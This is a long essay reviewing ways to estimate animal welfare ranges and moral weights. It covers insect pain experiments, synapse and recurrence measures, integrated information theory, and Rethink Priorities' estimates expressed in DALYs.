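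Trade-offs between pain and reward are more closely connected to valence. In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022) tested 41 bumblebees, one at a time, with four feeders. Two feeders always held a 40% sugar solution. The other two held 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group, and the bees could tell the pairs apart by colour. After a round with no heating, the researchers heated the first pair to 55°C.

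When all four feeders held 40% sugar, heating two of them reduced their share of the bees' feeding from 50% to 30%. But the weaker the sugar in the cool feeders, the more the bees fed at the hot ones. Landings without feeding also fell by more than half between the bees' first trip and their last, which suggests that they had learned to go by colour or position instead of testing each feeder. The bees must therefore have compared the heat and the sugar in the brain, using memory, and not just in the nerves of the feet or tongue.

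The evidence for the trade-off itself is moderate. Bees fed less at the 40% feeders as the alternative improved even when no feeder was heated, so the relevant evidence is that heat made this decline steeper. That difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.039), and the heated round always came second.

Even a very clear trade-off would not show how much the heat hurt. Suppose a bee values 40% sugar at 4, 10% sugar at 1 and the heat at −2. It chooses the hot feeder, because 4 − 2 is more than 1. An animal whose values are 400, 100 and −200 makes the same choice, although everything matters to it a hundred times as much. Dung (2023) argues in *Dimensions of animal wellbeing* that behaviour depends on how an animal's preferences compare with each other, so it can't show that one species has stronger preferences overall than another. Dung expects researchers to turn to measurements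 of the brain, but nobody yet knows which measurement would put a bee's preferences and a rat's on the same scale.

### Evaluative richness

Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, propose describing a species by a profile with five dimensions instead of a single level of consciousness. An elephant, for example, probably has richer experiences of smell than a human but less detailed vision. The dimension most closely related to welfare is evaluative richness, which has two parts. Bandwidth is how many things an animal evaluates at once, and acuity is how small a difference it responds to. The two may vary separately. One species might weigh hunger, cold and danger but notice only large changes in each, while another weighs only hunger and cold but notices slight changes in either.

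Bandwidth could widen the welfare range if feelings add up. A hen that can be hungry, cold and frightened at once could then feel worse than one that can feel only one of these at a time. Dung thinks the number of evaluations an animal can experience at once very probably matters for this reason. Rethink Priorities is more sceptical, because the worst pain may take up all of an animal's attention, but it gives the additive view some weight.

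Acuity is easier to measure. *The psychophysics of sugar concentration discrimination and contrast evaluation in bumblebees* predicts that bumblebees will be indifferent between two sugar solutions when the relative difference is below about 0.1, so a typical bee should treat 40% and 38% solutions as equally good. Some marked bees strongly preferred one solution even when the difference was smaller, perhaps because they had an extra day to learn. The limit could just as easily come from the bee's tongue or memory as from its capacity for pleasure.

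Finer grading also widens the welfare range only if extra levels make the scale longer, as in Shevlin's expansion account. Birch and colleagues do not claim that an animal with richer evaluations feels more intensely. They noted that researchers had found trade-offs in rats, iguanas and hermit crabs but had not compared how sophisticated each species' evaluations were.

### Unlimited associative learning

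Some forms of learning may be evidence of sentience without measuring how much an animal can feel. In their 2019 book *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul*, Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka propose unlimited associative learning as a sign that a lineage has evolved consciousness. An animal with this ability can learn that a new combination of features, or a new series of actions, leads to something good or bad, and can then build on what it has learned. A bee might learn that a striped blue flower with a certain smell is worth visiting, although none of its ancestors met that combination. The learning is called "unlimited" because the possible associations are practically endless, though there are still things the animal can't learn.

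Ginsburg and Jablonka think an animal needs several abilities working together to learn this way. It has to bind features into one object, hold information over time, evaluate what happens to it and distinguish its own movements from changes in the world. They believe these abilities, together with a few others, are enough for a minimal kind of consciousness. If an animal learns this way, that is therefore evidence that it has the whole set.

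This makes it a marker of a threshold. The argument does not imply that a species that learns twice as fast feels pain that is twice as bad. A species that does not show the marker might still be conscious in some simpler way. The marker should therefore inform estimates of the probability of sentience, and anyone who also used it to raise the welfare range would need a separate reason.

One part of the evidence is trace conditioning, which is learning to link two events separated by a gap in time. Birch and colleagues cite evidence that people learn to connect a tone with a later puff of air to the eye only if they are aware of the two events and their order. Fruit flies can also learn across such a gap. We can't tell from the behaviour alone whether flies have some awareness or can learn this way without it, which humans apparently can't do.

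### Crickets and a hot probe

In an experiment published in May 2026, Thomas White, Kate Lynch and colleagues at the University of Sydney looked for signs of pain in house crickets. White and Lynch write in Down To Earth that they tested 40 males and 40 females, giving each cricket three treatments in random order: a probe at 65°C on one antenna, the same probe unheated, and no contact. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Insects Feel Pain?*, the probe was a soldering iron, held against the antenna for five seconds. The researchers then filmed each cricket for ten minutes, and observers who didn't know which treatment it had received scored the film.

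White and Lynch report that heat more than doubled the chance that a cricket would groom the touched antenna and roughly quadrupled the time it spent grooming. The crickets groomed mostly the heated side, but tended to groom both antennae equally after the other treatments. Grooming was most frequent at first and tapered off over several minutes. *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees* had already reported a similar result in the first two minutes after bees were touched at the same temperature.

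The crickets' response was clearly more than a flinch, and general agitation can't explain it because they directed it at one antenna. But the heated sensory neurons might have kept firing for a few minutes and driven the grooming directly. *A neural command circuit for grooming movement control* reports that artificially activating a group of sensory neurons in a fly's antennae is enough to make the fly groom its antennae. If a burn has a similar effect on a cricket, the grooming would be targeted and would fade gradually whether or not the cricket felt anything.

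White and Lynch describe the response as flexible. Yet *Flexible Self-Protection as Evidence of Pain-Like States in House Crickets*, the preprint of the study, reports that crickets groomed in the same way under lower-stress and higher-stress conditions. That consistency is not evidence that crickets adjust their grooming to circumstances. A better test would be whether they postpone grooming when food or a predator appears. The fourfold increase also can't serve as a measure of pain, because it only compares each cricket's grooming across trials, and a person might rub a mild itch for longer than a serious burn.

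### Well-studied species score higher

House crickets had no result for wound-tending until the 2026 experiment, which was positive. ScienceAlert's *Crickets Respond to Injuries in a Way That Suggests They Feel Pain* describes eight criteria that researchers use to judge whether an animal may feel pain. Flies and cockroaches have met six of them, and bees, wasps and ants have met four. Bees are hardly less flexible than cockroaches, so the gap probably has more to do with which experiments people have run than with how flexible the animals are. *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia in the ant* notes that, among insects, researchers had previously looked for chronic pain-like states only in one species of fruit fly.

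The same bias affects comparisons with larger animals. *Taxonomic counts of cognition in the wild* (2010) recommends counting published reports of innovation, tool use and deception, which exist for hundreds of birds and primates. Observers are much less likely to record an innovation by an octopus at night on the seabed.

Rethink Priorities reviewed over 90 traits in eleven farmed species and found less information about most invertebrates than about land vertebrates. Feelings were among the least studied traits. Treating unknown traits as absent gives invertebrates too little weight. Uneven standards of evidence can have the opposite effect. Rethink Priorities' first draft credited honeybees but not pigs with transitive inference (working out that A beats C from the facts that A beats B and B beats C), but a closer look showed that researchers had held pigs to a higher standard.

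### Flexible without feeling, rigid with it

Flexible behaviour may not need feelings, and better data would not solve this problem. Elwood (2025), in *Changing priorities about protective shelters*, reviews experiments in which crustaceans avoid a shelter if they receive a shock inside it, but use shelters more after a shock outside. These changes last long after the shock, so reflexes alone can't explain them. But a process that is more than a reflex can still be unconscious. For example, people with blindsight, who report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, can use information about objects there to guide their actions.

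Some trade-offs are also very simple. Gibbons and colleagues cite one in the roundworm, which has 302 neurons, but they note that worms respond to what they are sensing at the time, while the bees in their experiment relied on memory. A program could imitate the bees by subtracting 15 from the sugar percentage of any hot feeder and choosing the feeder with the highest result. It would accept the hot 40% feeder when the alternative was 10% or 20%, and refuse it when the alternative was 30% or 40%. Nobody would think the program suffers when it chooses the hot feeder.

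An animal with few options might still suffer intensely. Dung thinks intensity is the feature of a feeling that matters most for welfare, and that it varies partly independently of richness. A cluster headache is terrible because it hurts so much, and a numbing sadness can be very bad without being complex. An animal that learns slowly might even need a stronger signal than a clever one to stay away from danger. Both this idea and the assumption that feelings get stronger as behaviour gets more flexible are speculative.

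Behaviour is more useful for estimating whether an animal feels anything, and perhaps how many kinds of feeling it has, than for estimating how strong those feelings are. We can't tell from behaviour whether a bee's worst pain is a tenth or a ten-thousandth as bad as a human's.

### Simulated brains without bodies

A simulated fly brain with no body does nothing that an observer could record in an ethogram, so its behavioural repertoire is zero. Connecting it to a simulated body that can only walk, turn and groom raises the count to three, and a better body would raise it further, even if the simulated neurons stayed the same. This is already a practical problem, because researchers have connected models of fly brains to simulated bodies.

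Few people would judge a human's capacity to suffer by behaviour alone. Occasionally a surgical patient who has received a muscle relaxant wakes during the operation, unable to move but still able to feel severe pain. If a bodiless simulation can feel at all, it might likewise have a capacity to suffer that its behaviour does not show. Without signals from skin or a stomach, it might never enter some of the states it is capable of, but that would affect its actual welfare, not its welfare range.

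Tests of flexibility are easier to adapt. Researchers could give the model the signals that heat and sugar would produce in a real fly, then record the commands that would go to its legs if it had a body. They could also count distinct patterns of commands instead of behaviours, although they would again have to decide where one behaviour ends and the next begins.

A successful test would mean different things depending on how the model was made. If a programmer had trained it to pass, passing would be hardly any evidence of feeling, because the three-line bee program could pass too. If the programmer had copied the wiring of a real fly and the trade-off appeared without further adjustment, the copy would have preserved at least some of what produces the fly's choices. Whether it had also preserved feeling would depend on whether feeling comes from that wiring or from something the copy left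 out.

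## Connectivity, recurrence and integration

If feeling comes from how neurons are connected, measuring those connections might give better moral weights than counting neurons or watching behaviour. The simplest such measure is the number of synapses.

| Animal | Synapses | Human count as a multiple of it | The same multiple for neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 7,000 | about 21 billion | about 285 million |
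| Fruit fly, adult | about 50 million | about 3 million | about 620,000 |
| Mouse (cortex) | about 112 billion | about 1,340 | about 1,200 |
| Human (cortex) | about 150 trillion | 1 | 1 |

Nobody has counted every synapse in a mouse or human brain, so those two rows are estimates for the cortex. Pakkenberg and colleagues estimated the human figure at 150 trillion in *Aging and the human neocortex* (2003). The mouse figure is the 14 million neurons in its cortex multiplied by about 8,000 synapses each, an estimate by the anatomists Valentino Braitenberg and Almut Schüz.

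Counting synapses instead of neurons hardly changes the comparison between humans and mice, because a cortical neuron has thousands of synapses in both species. It changes comparisons with the fly and the worm much more, because they have only about 360 and 23 synapses per neuron, respectively. If moral weight is proportional to synapse count, one mouse equals about 2,240 flies, compared with 511 by neuron count, so a thousand flies no longer outweigh a mouse. Including synapses outside the mouse's cortex would raise the number of flies further.

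Synapse counts also depend on what we call a synapse. In a fly, a single release site often contacts several cells, and *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* counts each contact separately. Counting release sites would give a lower total. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2023) ignored connections of fewer than five synapses between two neurons, because software had detected the synapses and some were probably errors. That left about 33 million synapses, a third fewer than the full count.

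A weight based on synapses would also suggest that a toddler's pain matters more than an adult's, which few people would accept. The neurologist Peter Huttenlocher found in 1979 that synapses in one part of the frontal cortex are about 50% denser at the age of one or two than in adulthood, by which time the extra synapses have disappeared.

### Information-processing capacity

Two brains with the same number of synapses can differ in how fast they work. *Neuronal factors determining high intelligence* (Dicke and Roth, 2016) argues that intelligence in mammals depends on information-processing capacity, the amount of information a brain can process in a given time, and that this capacity depends on the number of cortical neurons, how densely they are packed, how far apart they are and how fast signals travel along their fibres. By this standard, humans rank first, followed by great apes and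 then monkeys. Whales and elephants rank much lower because they have a thin cortex, sparse neurons and slow fibres. Crows and parrots have small, tightly packed neurons, which may explain their high intelligence.

A signal can take longer to arrive in a large brain than in a small one, even along a faster fibre, because it has farther to travel. If a signal in a small brain travels 1 millimetre at 1 metre per second, it arrives after 1 millisecond. In a large brain, a signal might travel 50 millimetres at 10 metres per second and take 5 milliseconds.

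But researchers have not agreed on a formula for combining these factors into one number. We know that an elephant's cortex has about a third as many neurons as a human's, but not how much further to discount it for its slower signals. Speeds also vary between fibres in the same brain, so no single speed represents even one species. Shriver adds that some invertebrates rely more on neurons that signal without all-or-nothing pulses. He concludes that no single metric captures overall processing power, which removes one of the main attractions of neuron counts, that they are easy to measure.

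Even a good formula would include circuits that have nothing to do with valence, as a whole-brain neuron count does. If faster signals give an animal more experience per second, using the formula in the welfare range would also count speed twice, because the subjective rate would already include it.

### Recurrence

On some theories of consciousness, the direction of connections matters more than their number. In a feed-forward network, signals travel only from the senses towards the muscles, while in a recurrent network they also return to the cells that sent them, either directly or through other cells.

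The neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory holds that conscious vision begins when later visual areas of the cortex send signals back to earlier ones and the two keep exchanging them. Within about a tenth of a second of an image reaching the eye, activity sweeps through the visual areas and on towards the areas that control movement. Lamme thinks this first sweep is unconscious, even though it can identify an object and start a response.

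Some evidence for the theory comes from backward masking, in which an experimenter flashes a picture and quickly replaces it with a pattern. People often report seeing only the pattern. Recordings in monkeys suggest that the pattern disrupts the returning signals but not the first sweep. A critic can reply that returning signals may be needed only to hold on to an image long enough to report it. The theory also gives a reason to leave the cerebellum, whose circuits are mostly feed-forward, out of neuron counts.

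In *The connectome of an insect brain*, Winding, Pedigo and colleagues (2023) measured recurrence in the brain of a fruit fly larva. The brain has 3,016 neurons, including those that bring signals into it, and about 548,000 synapses. The team traced likely signal paths from each neuron for up to five steps, then checked whether the neurons those paths reached sent signals back. By this test, 41% of the brain's neurons were recurrent.

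The most recurrent neurons included dopamine-releasing neurons that help the larva learn what to approach or avoid. On average, 57% of the cells that one of these neurons reached also sent signals back to it. For Kenyon cells, the figure was 0.1%. This is a problem for anyone who both treats Kenyon cells as the insect counterpart of cortical neurons and thinks experience requires recurrence. But the measurement covered only the usual kind of connection, from one cell's output fibre to another's input branches. It left out contacts between output fibres, which make up a quarter of the larva's synapses and are especially common on some Kenyon cells.

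The adult fly is highly recurrent too. Lin and colleagues found that 93% of its neurons belong to a single network in which a signal could get from any neuron to any other and back. A one-way trip takes between four and five steps on average. If being on a loop of any length makes a neuron recurrent, at least 93% of the adult fly's neurons are recurrent. The larva's figure is therefore only 41% partly because that count stopped at five steps.

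Another measure is the "rich club", a group of well-connected neurons that connect to each other more often than chance would predict. Lin and colleagues put about 40,000 neurons in the adult fly's rich club, or 30% of the brain. The roundworm's rich club has 11 neurons, or 4%. According to *Rich-club in the brain’s macrostructure*, ten of these are command neurons that help the worm crawl forwards or backwards.

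These percentages don't show a sevenfold difference in integration. Lin and colleagues describe their cut-off for membership as arbitrary, and the worm's result depends on which kind of connection is counted. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* maps signalling by neuropeptides, chemicals that carry signals between neurons without a synapse, and finds a rich club of 156 neurons, more than half the worm's nervous system.

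A simpler measure hardly distinguishes the species. If one fly neuron sends signals to another, the chance that the second sends signals directly back is about 14%. Lin and colleagues found comparable values in the worm, part of a young zebrafish's brain and a small piece of mouse cortex.

If consciousness requires only some recurrence, worms, flies, mice and humans all have it. That would be a reason to think worms and flies are more likely to be sentient, though Lamme's evidence concerns vision, and a loop that controls crawling may not be the relevant kind. We still wouldn't know how much any of them can feel. For that we would need a measure of how strongly a whole system is integrated, and a reason to think that stronger integration means more welfare.

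### Calculating Φ

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, identifies consciousness with the power of a system's parts to affect each other as a single whole. Its proposed measure of this integration, Φ, is the degree to which the whole does more than its parts would do separately.

Suppose neurons A and B copy each other. At each step, A does what B did one step earlier, and B does what A did. At the moment, A is firing and B is silent. Balduzzi and Tononi (2008), in *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, calculate the integrated information of such a pair as follows:

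- **Perturb:** We put the pair into each of its four possible states and see which of them leads to the present one. Only the state with B firing and A silent does. The present state therefore narrows four equally likely pasts down to one, which is worth 2 bits, or the answers to two yes-or-no questions.
- **Partition:** We cut the connections and give each neuron random input instead. A's firing now tells us nothing about what A was doing a step earlier, and the same goes for B. The separate parts provide 0 bits.
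- **Compare:** The whole provides 2 bits more than the parts, so the integrated information is 2 bits.

A larger system can be cut in many ways, and the theory uses the cut that makes the least difference relative to its size. Two pairs like this with no connection between them provide 4 bits together, but we can separate one pair from the other without losing anything, so the group of four scores zero. A camera sensor with a million light detectors scores zero for the same reason. Adding neurons therefore raises Φ only if they are connected in the right way.

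Suppose we remove the connection from B to A, leaving only the one from A to B. The 2008 measure still gives this pair 1 bit. Later versions, including the one in Marshall, Grasso and colleagues' *System Integrated Information* (2023), also cut connections in one direction at a time. Cutting from B to A changes nothing because that connection is already gone, so Φ is zero. Φ is also zero for every other purely feed-forward network, however large or capable.

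This result makes the theory hard to test. Doerig and colleagues (2019) point out in *The unfolding argument* that for any recurrent network, we can build a feed-forward one that gives the same responses to the same inputs over a limited time, though it may need far more neurons. The two networks would give identical reports of their experience, yet one would have high Φ and the other none. Experiments on consciousness usually depend on reports, so they could not show that the theory is right to treat the two networks differently. A defender can answer that we know from our own case that recurrent brains are conscious, and that we have no such evidence about feed-forward networks.

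Nobody can calculate Φ exactly for a real nervous system, because there are too many ways to divide one. The number of ways to split n neurons into two groups and cut the connections from one group to the other is 2ⁿ − 2, which is 14 for four neurons and about 8 × 10⁹⁰ for a worm's 302. An exact calculation would also have to include cuts into more than two parts and repeat the search for every subset of the neurons, since the theory counts only the highest-scoring of any overlapping sets as conscious.

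The definition of Φ is also still changing. *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*, published in April 2026, revises the formula again, so a moral weight based on Φ could change without any new discovery about animals.

### Approximations in flies and people

*Integrated information structure collapses with anesthetic loss of conscious arousal in Drosophila* (Leung, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) estimated Φ from recordings of 13 fruit flies, first awake and then under the anaesthetic isoflurane. A probe recorded electrical activity at 15 points across each fly's brain. The researchers treated each point as "on" when its voltage was above its median and "off" otherwise, then calculated how the pattern at one moment predicted the pattern 4 milliseconds later. To keep the calculation manageable, they analysed four points at a time, which gave 1,365 combinations.

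Φ fell under anaesthesia in 12 of the 13 flies. It fell in the outer, sensory parts of the brain as well as the centre, which suggests that signals return throughout the fly's brain when it is awake. But Leung and colleagues say the result can't confirm the theory, since nobody knows whether flies are conscious at all. They also found that a score calculated separately for each recording point distinguished waking from anaesthesia about as well as Φ did. A drop in Φ may therefore reflect a general change in brain activity rather than a specific loss of integration.

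Similar results exist for mammals. *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown* (2026) applied a simpler measure of integration between pairs of regions to brain scans. Average integration fell under several anaesthetics in humans, macaques, marmosets and mice, except with one combination of drugs in mice. However, *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition* reports that a revised version of the measure fell consistently when people lost consciousness, but an older version did not.

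These studies compare each species with itself. The fly's values come from four points, each reflecting the activity of many neurons, and would change if the number or spacing of the points changed. Dividing these values by a value from a human brain scan would not give a moral weight.

Doctors already have a more practical measure for people, the perturbational complexity index. A magnetic coil on the scalp sends a brief pulse into the cortex, and electrodes record how the activity spreads. A computer then compresses the recording as it would a file, and the less it compresses, the higher the index. The recording compresses well if the pulse causes only a local response or the same response everywhere, and poorly if different areas respond in different ways while still affecting each other.

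*Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (Casarotto et al., 2016) set a cut-off for the index using 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious. They included healthy people who were awake, asleep or under anaesthesia, and patients with brain injuries who could communicate. A value of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious cases without error. The index then detected consciousness in 36 of 38 patients who showed minimal but definite signs of it. It was also above the cut-off in 9 of 43 patients who seemed unresponsive, some of whom may have been conscious without being able to show it.

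The index is much better validated than any other measure in this section, but all of that validation rests on what people said or did. Flies and mice can't give us reports from which to set their own cut-offs. Researchers have adapted the index for rats, but they used electrodes inside the brain and a different calculation, so rat and human scores are on different scales. The same pulse would also reach a much larger share of a mouse's brain than of a human's.

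The index also does not measure how much someone can feel. In the first study to use it, healthy, awake people scored between 0.44 and 0.67, but nobody thinks the lowest scorer has only two thirds of the highest scorer's capacity for pain.

### Conscious grids

In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a test of integrated information theory against global workspace theory, which holds that we become conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it widely. Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions in advance, and researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images. The results contradicted at least one important prediction of each theory. The back of the cortex did not show the sustained synchrony that integrated information theory predicted, and when an image disappeared, the front mostly lacked the burst of activity that global workspace theory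 predicted.

The experiment didn't measure Φ, so it has little bearing on whether Φ is a good measure of how conscious something is. In a 2014 blog post, *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that it is not. He showed that a large enough circuit doing simple, repetitive arithmetic could have a far higher Φ than a human brain. A large enough flat grid of identical logic gates, each connected to its neighbours, could too. Any cut that divides a big grid roughly in half breaks many connections, so Φ keeps rising as the grid grows. Balduzzi and Tononi had already noted in 2008 that grids could reach high values, though inefficiently.

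Tononi accepted the conclusion, replying that a large enough grid would be conscious and that our intuitions about such cases are unreliable. He pointed out that parts of the cortex at the back of the head are arranged like grids, and that they seem to give us our sense of space. Someone staring at a blank wall experiences a wide expanse even though very little is happening. Aaronson answered that we can judge a theory of consciousness only by whether it gets the clear cases right, and that a theory that implies a grid is more conscious than a person gets one of the clearest wrong.

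Even if Tononi is right about grids, it doesn't follow that we should put building them ahead of helping people, because an experience of empty space need not be pleasant or unpleasant. We might have to if moral weight were proportional to Φ, but a being could have a very high Φ and a welfare range of zero. To use Φ as a proxy for the welfare range, we would need to know how much of a system's integration contributes to valence, and the theory has no accepted way to work that out.

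### Computers

Unlike a grid, an emulation running on a conventional computer has almost no consciousness according to the theory. Φ depends on how physical components affect each other, and a computer's physical components are its transistors, not the neurons it simulates. Each transistor affects only a few others, and a processor passes data through narrow channels in an order set by a clock. The computer therefore counts as many tiny systems, each with very low Φ. This remains true if it switches from simulating a worm to simulating a person, because changing the program doesn't change the wiring.

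In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay and colleagues (2024) designed a simple programmable computer that exactly reproduces the behaviour of a four-unit system. By the theory's measure, the original system forms a single whole, while the computer splits into fragments. They argue that the same would hold for a computer simulating every neuron in a human brain. However, a chip whose physical circuits were connected like a brain could be conscious, because the integration would be in the hardware.

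The result depends on which components we treat as units. *Intrinsic units* (2026) shows that a system can score higher when we group its smallest parts into larger units. A defender of the verdict therefore has to show that no grouping of a computer's transistors scores highly.

Many philosophers reject the verdict because they think what a system computes matters, rather than what it is made of. An accurate emulation of a person would complain of a toothache in the same words as the original, and apparently for the same reasons. Supporters of the theory reply that a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. Critics answer that pain may be more like addition, which a simulated calculator really does perform.

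The disagreement matters more for moral weight than any dispute about neuron counts. If the theory is right, an emulation with 86 billion simulated neurons on ordinary hardware has almost no moral weight, while a living fly might have some. Someone who gives the theory a one-in-four chance of being right should, for that reason alone, lower their estimate of the probability that the emulation is sentient by about a quarter.

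## Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges

Neuron counts, behaviour and connectivity each have problems as the sole basis for a moral weight, so Rethink Priorities tried combining many proxies. Its Moral Weight Project, which did most of its research in 2021 and 2022, estimated welfare ranges for eleven farmed species, from pigs to silkworms. In *Do we need a new Moral Weights Project?*, Nick Laing writes that these estimates are quoted in almost every post about animal welfare on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who compare ways of doing good.

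### Scoring the traits

The project assumed hedonism and unitarianism, so the team looked for traits that might show how intense an animal's pleasures and pains can get. It chose more than 90, including parental care, anxiety-like behaviour and reversal learning. With eleven species, that made about a thousand questions such as "do carp have this trait?" According to Rethink Priorities, the reviewers often spent two or three hours on each. If nobody had studied the species itself, they looked at its family and then its order.

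They gave each question one of five verdicts, each standing for a range of probabilities. The last column of the table shows the average probability that Duffy used when she later turned the verdicts into numbers.

| Verdict | Reviewers' probability that the animal has the trait | Average probability in the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Likely yes | 75–100% | 87.5% |
| Lean yes | 50–75% | 62.5% |
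| Unknown | 50% | 0% |
| Lean no | 25–50% | 37.5% |
| Likely no | 0–25% | 12.5% |

New reviewers rechecked 15% of the traits for each species. They never reversed a yes or a no, but they changed a handful of unknowns to "lean yes".

### From scores to welfare ranges

Duffy combined the verdicts with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with random inputs to show how much the answer varies. In each of 10,000 runs, the program set at random whether the animal had each trait, using the probabilities above. A pig with a "likely yes" for some trait therefore had it in about seven runs out of eight. The program then added up the animal's traits, giving five times as much weight to those the team was most confident about as to the rest.

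Suppose the list has two of these important traits and ten others. A human, whom the team assumed to have every trait, scores 20. An animal with one important trait and five others scores 10. The simplest model divides the animal's score by the human's, which gives a welfare range of 0.5. Another model cubes both scores first, which gives 0.125. A third divides an animal's score for traits related to feeling by its score for cognitive traits, on the theory that reasoning about feelings weakens them. An animal with 80% of the human score for feeling and 50% for cognition would have a welfare range of 1.6, wider than a human's.

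Duffy used eight models of this kind and added a ninth, the animal's neuron count as a fraction of a human's. Each had a weight of one ninth. The results also include a small adjustment for how fast each animal sees and a discount for the chance that it isn't sentient. Rethink Priorities published these figures in January 2023:

| Species | Median | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005–1.031 |
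| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002–0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004–1.471 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0–0.568 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0–0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0–0.513 |
| Crayfish | 0.038 | 0–0.491 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0–1.149 |
| Crabs | 0.023 | 0–0.414 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0–0.196 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0–0.073 |

The range for pigs runs from almost nothing to slightly more than a human, but the median is more useful than that suggests, because most of the spread comes from disagreement between the models. The neuron-count model gives pigs about 0.005, and because it has a ninth of the weight, it fills the bottom ninth of the distribution. Without it, the 5th percentile for pigs rises to 0.199, while the median only rises from 0.512 to 0.565 (Duffy's figures come from a slightly different run). The high end comes mainly from the model of undiluted feelings. Rejecting both models leaves a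 much narrower range.

As Duffy points out, these percentiles also leave out the possibility that the whole approach is wrong, because they describe only uncertainty within the method.

### The hen in DALYs

Organisations that fund health programmes often measure benefits in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. One DALY is the loss of one year of human life in full health. A year lived with an illness or injury counts as a fraction of a DALY. For example, a year with a broken thigh bone counts as about 0.3 DALYs.

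Fischer (2023), in *How to Express Improvements in Animal Welfare in DALYs-averted*, explains why we can't simply apply this scale to hens. Most hens in conventional cages have fractures of the keel bone, part of the breastbone. If we therefore also gave a year in a cage a score of 0.3, we would be equating it with the loss of almost four months of healthy human life, which assumes that a fracture is as bad for a hen as for a person. The welfare range replaces this assumption with an estimate.

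The later version of Rethink Priorities' hen example uses invented numbers, with a human welfare range from −50 to 50 and a hen's from −5 to 5. The negative half of the hen's range is 10% as large as the positive half of the human's. Moving from a conventional cage to a cage-free system raises a hen's welfare by 25% of that negative half, or 2.5% of the human positive half (Rethink Priorities mistakenly prints 2.25%). Averting one DALY is equivalent to gaining the whole human positive half for a year, so the move averts the equivalent of 0.025 DALYs per hen per year.

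Moving 40 hens for a year is therefore worth one year of healthy human life. With the published median of 0.332 instead of 10%, each hen gains 0.083 DALYs, so it takes about 12 hens. At the 5th percentile, it would take 2,000 hens, and at the 95th, about five.

The example also assumes that hens can feel as good as they can feel bad. If a hen's range ran from −9 to 1, it would still be 10% of the human range, but the same move would gain her 2.25 units instead of 1.25, or 0.045 DALYs. Rethink Priorities pairs this hen with a human whose range runs from 0 to 100 and reports 0.225 DALYs, but 2.25 divided by 100 is 0.0225, which is slightly lower than the result in the original example.

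For some decisions, these differences don't matter. Fischer cites three estimates that compare corporate campaigns for chicken welfare with the best health charities. If a chicken's welfare counted as much as a person's, the campaigns would do between 5,000 and 45,000 times as much good per dollar. The health charities would do more good per dollar only if a chicken's weight were below about 1/5,000 on the lowest estimate or 1/45,000 on the highest. Even the neuron-based weight of 1/390 is well above both thresholds. But these estimates date from 2016 to 2022, and companies may already have made the cheapest improvements.

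### The 2024 book

In *New Open Access Book*, his announcement of *Weighing Animal Welfare*, Fischer says that the basic method is the same as in the first edition. But the models and figures changed.

The first edition left out the equality model, which gives every species the same welfare range as a human, because critics might have accused the team of stacking the deck in favour of animals. The book includes it. The book also replaces the nine equally weighted models with three, whose weights Grilo quotes in a comment on *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?*:

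- **Simple additive model (60%):** the more of 48 behavioural traits a species has, the wider its range.
- **Neurophysiological model (30%):** the range depends on the number of neurons in total, the number in areas that handle and combine sensory information, and how densely they are packed.
- **Equality model (10%):** all ranges are equal.

The 10% weight on the equality model has a large effect on the estimates for small animals. If an animal has a 50% chance of being sentient, the equality model alone adds 0.05 to its expected welfare range, which is nearly four times the first edition's median for black soldier flies.

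*Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants* (Grilo, 2025) lists the book's means and compares them with the first edition's medians. The table also includes the means from Duffy's report on the first edition.

| | First edition, median | First edition, mean | Book, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.484 | 0.44 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.326 | 0.40 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.349 | 0.27 |
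| Carp | 0.089 | 0.175 | 0.24 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0.044 | 0.073 |

Grilo's list gives 0.27 for shrimp, the same as for octopuses. He later gave the book's figure for shrimp as 0.080, so the 0.27 is probably a copying error.

Grilo says that the book's means and medians hardly differ. If so, the medians for black soldier flies and shrimp both rose between the editions, the one for flies more than fivefold. The means changed much less, and the mean for shrimp fell by more than half. The mean is the right figure for calculating the expected benefit of helping a billion shrimp, so the book implies a smaller benefit than the first edition did.

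Fischer told Grilo that the team now stands behind only what it published in the book. The book has no estimate for larvae, so nothing replaces the estimate of 0.002 for silkworms, which are larvae.

### Unstudied traits and graded traits

The first edition counted unstudied traits as absent, even though the reviewers' scale assigned "unknown" a probability of 50%. A species therefore scored higher for a trait it probably lacked than for one nobody had studied, so a study that found evidence against a trait could raise the species' score.

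Counting unknown traits as absent can greatly lower an animal's welfare range. Suppose an animal certainly has 20 of 40 equally important traits, and nobody has studied the other 20. Its range is 0.5 if unknown traits count as absent and 0.75 if each has an even chance of being present. Cubing the scores gives about 0.13 and 0.42. Rethink Priorities replies that this choice at least works against animals, so nobody can accuse the team of using gaps in the evidence to inflate the results.

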